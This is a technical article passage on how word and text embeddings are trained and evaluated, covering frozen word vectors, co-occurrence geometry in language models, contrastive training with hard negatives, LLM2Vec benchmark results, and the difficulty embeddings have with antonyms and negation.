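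Freezing the word vectors worked best on unfamiliar kinds of text and on words without labelled examples. It is also safer when the vectors make up most of a model's trainable parameters. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes a very small language model built on word vectors from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The model quickly overfitted when the vectors were trained too, and most of its apparent progress came from changes to them, so the researchers froze the vectors.

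One recent result revises the claim that unseen words stay where they are. Many language models use the same vectors to read words and to predict them. Every prediction compares all the words in the vocabulary, so even a word that never occurs has its vector changed at each step. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that, under common training settings, two unseen words i and j then move together. If the model gives them almost no probability, each step multiplies the distance between their vectors by at most about

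1 − λη

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 5,000 steps. Lazić and colleagues found the effect in Google's Gemma 3 models, which include 99 unused tokens for later use, and showed that the tokens' similar vectors are a poor starting point for fine-tuning. In their own experiments with logic problems, freezing the vectors or resetting them regularly was part of the remedy.

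Restrained fine-tuning did best on reading comprehension and inference, and newer work has applied it to whole language models, where forgetting is far more severe than in Zhang and colleagues' word vectors. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model 1,000 new facts, then tested it on other questions. Its F1 score on these questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, but by only 11% when each step changed just the few memory entries that the new fact used much more than ordinary text did. Like the penalty on word vectors, this last method left most of the model unchanged.

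*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) repeated the comparison with medical exam questions. The sparse method again caused less forgetting, but it raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning.

In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) taught new facts to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that freezing weights did not reduce recall, which was about 99% under every setting. With full fine-tuning, the model's lowest accuracy on three older tests fell from 0.577 to 0.263, close to guessing. Freezing one type of layer and a random third of the weights in the others kept it at 0.426, and choosing that third by how much changing the weights would disturb the model's output kept it at 0.502. Even then the model lost some of its earlier ability, because a frozen part still receives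 altered inputs from the parts that train. "Awful" had the reverse problem, because its vector stayed fixed while the classifier and the words around it changed.

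## Text embeddings made from language models

Large language models also learn by predicting text, so the case against using unaltered word vectors partly applies to them. They predict from much richer contexts than Skip-gram does, and their internal vectors contain more of the distinctions that tasks need. But the cosine between two of these vectors is still a poor measure of whether two texts are similar in the way a task requires. Developers usually correct this with further training on labelled pairs of texts.

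### A vector for each occurrence

Skip-gram gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. Researchers call such vectors static. In a language model, a word's vector depends on the text around it. Liu, Kusner and Blunsom (2020), in *A Survey on Contextual Embeddings*, describe these contextual vectors as a function of the entire input:

h_i = f(e_1, e_2, …, e_N)

Here e_1 to e_N are static vectors for the N tokens of the text (words or pieces of words), f is the network, and h_i is the new vector for token i. "May" therefore gets one vector in "we met in May" and another in "you may leave". BERT uses the words on both sides. Models of the GPT kind use only the preceding words, because they learn to predict the next token, with the loss

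L = −Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Language models are still trained to predict words, but predicting well from a longer context requires distinctions that a five-word window rarely reveals, such as the one between "good" and "bad". A model that has read "I walked out after ten minutes. The film was" can lower its loss by giving "bad" a higher probability than "good". Language models can also use word order. "Not bad but good" and "not good but bad" contain the same words, so CBOW's average is the same for both, but a language model can give them different vectors.

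### Co-occurrence in language models

Even so, much of the arrangement of vectors in language models seems to come from simple co-occurrence. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) derived a next-word prediction counterpart to the PMI result. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning the whole preceding text. Each entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise, minus the column's average. In a well-trained model, the word and context vectors approximately reproduce the strongest patterns in this table.

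The examples are sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", which a plant name can complete. The strongest pattern separates plants from animals, although nobody labelled the words as either. The next strongest separates mammals such as "dog" from other animals such as "trout". The theory leaves out how a real network computes its vectors, because it treats every context's vector as freely adjustable. It also assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words.

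In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) compared co-occurrence counts with the vectors of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. If it depended only on that interval, the two strongest patterns in the counts would give month number t the coordinates cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), which place the months in order around a circle. The researchers found this circle both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma's vectors.

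The circle of months in the word vectors survived when all the counts for pairs of months were replaced with the values expected by chance. Words such as "ski" occur more often with "December" than with "August", so the rest of the vocabulary also carries information about the seasons. "May" was a problem for the static vectors because of its other meaning. In Gemma, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer.

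Co-occurrence can also produce nested categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's tree of categories tend to occur together more often. An invented table of four words illustrates the consequence. "Flower" and "tree" belong to the plant branch, and "bird" and "fish" belong to the animal branch. The co-occurrence entry is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for two words in the same branch, and 0.1 for words in different branches.

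1. Give the two plants a weight of +1 and the two animals a weight of −1. Multiplying the row for "flower" by these weights gives 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2. The other rows also return 1.2 times their own weight, so this pattern has a strength of 1.2.
2. Now give "flower" +1, "tree" −1 and the animals 0. The row for "flower" gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the pattern that separates the two plants has a strength of 0.6. The one that separates "bird" from "fish" is equally strong.
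3. The broad division is stronger as long as words in the same branch occur together more than words in different branches. It therefore enters the vectors first.

Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this for trees in which every category splits in two. They then sampled many such trees from WordNet, each with three levels of splits, and compared the predicted patterns with those in word2vec and in the vectors Gemma 2B uses to predict the next word. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions much better than they did when the words were shuffled. The test covered only nouns with a single sense among the candidate words.

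This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between context and meaning, because knowing that a bird is an animal ordinarily counts as knowing something about meaning. The same calculation shows which parts of meaning could be lost. If "flower" and "tree" had an entry of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the pattern separating them would have a strength of only 0.1, and vectors with few dimensions would probably lose it. The pattern separating opposites such as "good" and "bad" is likely to be similarly weak.

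However, co-occurrence does not explain everything in a language model. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tried to predict the average vector of each frequent token at every layer. They replaced attention, which lets tokens take in information from one another, with three simpler versions. They scored each version by the cosine between predicted and real average vectors, after subtracting the overall mean.

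| Replacement for attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Each token processed alone | 0.797 | 0.686 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| The model's own average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |

Co-occurrence counts improved the prediction by only about 0.04 over processing each token alone. The averages also leave out whatever a model does with one particular text. To measure that, Adler and colleagues took Pythia, a family of models saved throughout training, and replaced attention with an average that ignores word order. The replacement hardly changed the loss for about the first hundred training steps, but then the gap between the two losses grew quickly. By the end of training, larger models had lower losses than smaller ones with normal attention, but similar losses with averaged attention. The advantage of the larger models therefore depends on how they use the context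 they are given, which a table of word pairs cannot record.

### From many vectors to one

Search engines and programs that group documents need a single vector for each text, called a text embedding. A language model produces a vector for every token, so the developer has to reduce these to one, a step known as pooling. The usual methods are to average all the vectors, to take a weighted average that favours later tokens, or to use only the last token's vector. The last token's vector is a natural choice for a GPT-style model because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text.

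None of these vectors has been trained for comparison by cosine, and contrastive training supplies that. It needs pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, along with texts that don't belong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, give the standard loss for a query q, a matching text d⁺ and non-matching texts d⁻:

L = −log { exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / [exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, d⁻)/τ)] }

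The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest wrong texts. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the right text.

Suppose the query is "The film was good", the matching text is "I enjoyed the film", and the wrong texts are "The film was bad" and "The train was late". The query's original cosines with these three texts are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20, in that order, and τ is 0.1.

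1. Dividing by τ and taking exponentials gives about 1,097, 8,103 and 7.
2. The right text gets a probability of 1,097/9,207, or 0.12, and the loss is 2.13.
3. Each wrong text pushes in proportion to its own probability. "The film was bad" has 0.88 and "The train was late" has 0.0008, so practically all the pressure falls on the opposite.
4. If training moves the first two cosines to 0.85 and 0.60, the right text's probability rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.08.

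The calculation depends on someone choosing "The film was bad" as a wrong text. Developers call such close but wrong examples hard negatives. If the only wrong text had been the one about the train, the loss would have been close to zero from the start, and the embeddings of the opposite texts would have stayed close together.

Contrastive training resembles negative sampling in Skip-gram, except that labels, instead of closeness in a text, decide what belongs together.

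### The same model before and after training

The clearest comparison of the stages dates from 2024. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, turned several language models into embedding models and scored them on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which then had 56 English datasets. They did this in four steps:

- They let each token use the words after it as well as those before it.
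- They hid some words and trained the model to fill them in, so that it learned to use both directions.
- They trained it contrastively without labels. The model processes the same sentence twice while randomly switching off parts of the network, which gives two slightly different vectors. Training pulls these together and pushes other sentences away. The method is called SimCSE.
- They trained it contrastively on about 1.5 million labelled examples.

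These are the scores for Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters:

| Stage | Retrieval | Sentence similarity | Classification | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.43 | 58.59 | 71.14 | 42.46 |
| Both directions, hidden words | 19.74 | 71.90 | 72.51 | 49.43 |
| Contrastive, no labels | 38.05 | 78.50 | 74.07 | 56.80 |
| Contrastive, labelled pairs | 56.05 | 83.69 | 76.72 | 64.72 |

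Retrieval scores rose by almost 46 points and classification scores by less than six. MTEB's classification tasks train a small classifier on the frozen vectors, while its retrieval tasks rank passages by similarity. The original model's vectors already contained most of the information the classifier needed, but their cosine similarities were nearly useless for search. Frozen word vectors behaved in much the same way in sentiment classification.

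How much labelled training adds depends on whether other steps come before it. As the last step, it added 7.9 points. When BehnamGhader and colleagues applied it directly to the original model, it added 20.7 points, for a score of 63.20, and including the other steps added only 1.5 more. Those steps are evidently largely unnecessary when labels are available, but they can't fully replace labelled training. The unlabelled contrastive step made no difference to the final score if labelled training followed, though it helped the model learn from fewer examples.

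After unlabelled contrastive training, the models did worse on tasks that label individual words, such as finding names, than they had after the hidden-word step alone, because their vectors had become more suited to whole sentences.

Newer models show gains of similar size. Sun and colleagues compared four models before and after labelled contrastive training, again on 56 datasets:

| Model | Before | After |
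|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.33 | 43.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.34 | 47.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.12 | 52.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.49 | 54.34 |

Here classification improved by 11 to 18 points, at least about as much as retrieval. This does not fit the Mistral results, but the untrained models started unusually low on classification. Llama-3.2-3B scored 47.36, while an older 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 59.79 in the 2024 study. The trained models also finished about ten points or more below Mistral after training on a copy of the same public data. Differences in set-up probably explain part of both results.

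In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) applied their earlier recipe to Qwen-3-8B and tested it on a newer version of MTEB with 41 English tasks. Without labels, the model scored 56.8. Methods that train on labelled pairs still scored higher, so labels still helped after two years of improvements in language models.

Their new method closes over 60% of the gap to those methods without using labelled pairs. It gives a question a vector that represents the answer the model would write. The language model, which stays frozen, first generates answers to 160,000 questions. The program then adds ten special tokens to each question and trains them, with two small networks, so that their combined vector matches an embedding of the answer. With Qwen-3-8B, this scored 61.9. Most of the improvement was in grouping texts (40.6 to 49.8) and sentence similarity (72.6 to 79.7), while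 retrieval barely changed (42.7 to 43.3). The frozen model evidently contained information about these texts that ordinary pooling did not extract.

### Pooling, narrow cones and training without labels

These gains don't by themselves prove that next-word prediction leaves out what embedding tasks need, because pooling may also lose information. In a GPT-style model, the vectors of early tokens contain nothing about later words, but averaging includes them anyway. One can test this without any training by giving the model the text twice and averaging only the vectors from the second copy, whose tokens can draw on the whole first copy. In the 2024 study, this raised Mistral-7B from 42.46 to 50.26, but raised two Llama models of similar size by only about one point each. Full training added roughly 20 points to each of these models, so poor pooling accounts for at most a third of the gain,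 and usually much less.

A related possibility is that no single vector in the model ever had to summarise a text. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) tested a training stage in which the model has to reconstruct text from an embedding. On 15 MTEB tasks, this stage raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from 46.23 to 59.11. Contrastive training alone raised it to 63.95, and both together raised it to 65.19. Much of the improvement can thus come from learning to summarise a text in one vector, with either a reconstruction or a contrastive loss.

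The vectors may also be crowded into a narrow cone. Language models tend to produce vectors with a large part in common, which makes every cosine high. Suppose two texts have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, but without the shared 10 they point in opposite directions. High cosines do not necessarily spoil a ranking, however. If every vector consists of the same shared part m plus an individual part of length r at right angles to it, the cosine between two texts with individual parts a and b is

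(|m|² + a · b) / (|m|² + r²)

This rises and falls with a · b, so the order of the search results is the same with or without m. The cone harms the results only when the individual parts differ in length or overlap with the shared part, which may well happen in practice. Adler and colleagues subtract the mean from all their vectors for this reason. Doing the same to an untrained model's vectors and rerunning MTEB would show how much of the gain comes from removing the cone. The unlabelled contrastive step probably corrects some of this crowding, since it pushes random sentences apart. BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that this step otherwise leaves the relations between nearby texts mostly unchanged, whereas labelled training rearranges the space around the labels.

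The strongest evidence that unlabelled training is effective comes from *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), which compared differently trained versions of the same language models on nine sets of sentence-similarity ratings. Before contrastive training, the scores of one model's versions differed by as much as 30 points. After identical SimCSE-style training, they were within 0.86 points of each other, even for versions that had learned from deliberately randomised synonyms. The initial gaps must have come mostly from how well cosine similarity reflected what the models had learned. So a low score before contrastive training is weak evidence that a model failed to learn something from prediction.

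Training with labels after the unlabelled steps raised Mistral's retrieval score by another 18 points, a gain that these explanations do not cover. A question and its answer often share few words, and comparing a sentence with a slightly altered copy of itself does not train a model to place the question and answer close together.

### Opposites and negated sentences

Opposites remain close in newer embeddings. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared thousands of pairs of synonyms and antonyms in five sets of vectors and found that the two kinds of pair had quite similar distributions of cosines. Luisto then subtracted one word's vector from the other's and trained classifiers to tell synonyms from antonyms by the difference. No word occurred in both the training and the test pairs. A small neural network had the following accuracy:

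| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 63.5% |
| word2vec | 64.7% |
| BERT, static input vectors | 69.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 79.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 84.6% |

The OpenAI text embedding models separate antonyms from synonyms much better than word2vec does, but only with the help of a classifier. The improvement may not come from contrastive training, because their vectors also have up to 3,072 numbers, compared with 300 for word2vec, and the models differ in many other ways. A linear classifier did no better than guessing with any of the vectors. This is expected because reversing a pair of words reverses the difference vector, so a linear rule that recognises "good" minus "bad" will tend to reject "bad" minus "good".

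Negation causes a similar problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that the embeddings of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have high cosine similarity, and attributes this to the distributional hypothesis. To address it, the paper uses further contrastive training on groups of three texts written by a language model. These groups in effect supply the hard negatives that ordinary pairs lack.

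How a system compares two texts seems to matter at least as much as how it was trained. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) tested 20 models on documents that differed in a negation. Except for Sentence-T5, which had been trained for sentence similarity, the systems that turn the query and the document into separate vectors did badly on every type of negation. Nearly all the systems that process the query and the document together did well. They can check a "not" in one text against the corresponding words in the other, while a system with separate vectors compares the texts only by a single cosine similarity.

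*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) shows how little a "not" can change a cosine. It examined models that place images and captions in one vector space, and subtracted the vector for each concept from the vector for its negation. The differences pointed in broadly the same direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62, so the models had encoded negation fairly consistently. But the differences averaged only 31% of the length of a text vector. If the vectors for a concept and its negation both have length 1 and differ by that much, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. The vectors encode negation, as word2vec vectors often encoded the difference between "good" and "bad", but the rest of the text has a much larger effect on the cosine.

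### Instructions that specify the kind of similarity

No single set of cosine similarities can suit every task. A program that sorts reviews by subject should put "The film was good" close to "The film was bad", while one that sorts them by opinion should put them far apart. Many embedding models therefore accept an instruction. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) describes a common format, which puts a short definition of the task before the query. The model learns from labelled pairs for many tasks, each with its own instruction.

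Adding an instruction works only with contextual vectors. If a program averages static vectors, the instruction adds the same words to every text and can't make opinion count for more than subject. In a language model, the instruction changes the vector of every token after it. In 2024, BehnamGhader and colleagues could therefore leave the instruction's own tokens out of the average and still benefit from its effect on the other tokens. For their 2026 method, which represents answers, they reworded the instructions as requests, such as asking the model to generate text that answers the query.

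Part of the benefit may come just from giving the model a more familiar form of input, as with the short prompts in Ranjan's SimLex-999 test. Tests such as IntentEmotion and NYTClustering are meant to check more directly whether an embedding model follows its instructions.

### Where static vectors remain

Language models still start by looking up a static vector for every token (e_1 to e_N in the formula above), and the network builds the contextual vectors from these. Using static vectors on their own takes far less computation, since it requires looking up rows in a table rather than running a network with billions of parameters. Researchers also still train word2vec-style vectors to study how meaning arises from text, because the method is simple enough for exact proofs. Karkada et al. and Nava and Wyart both first derived their predictions for word vectors, then looked for the same patterns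 in Gemma.
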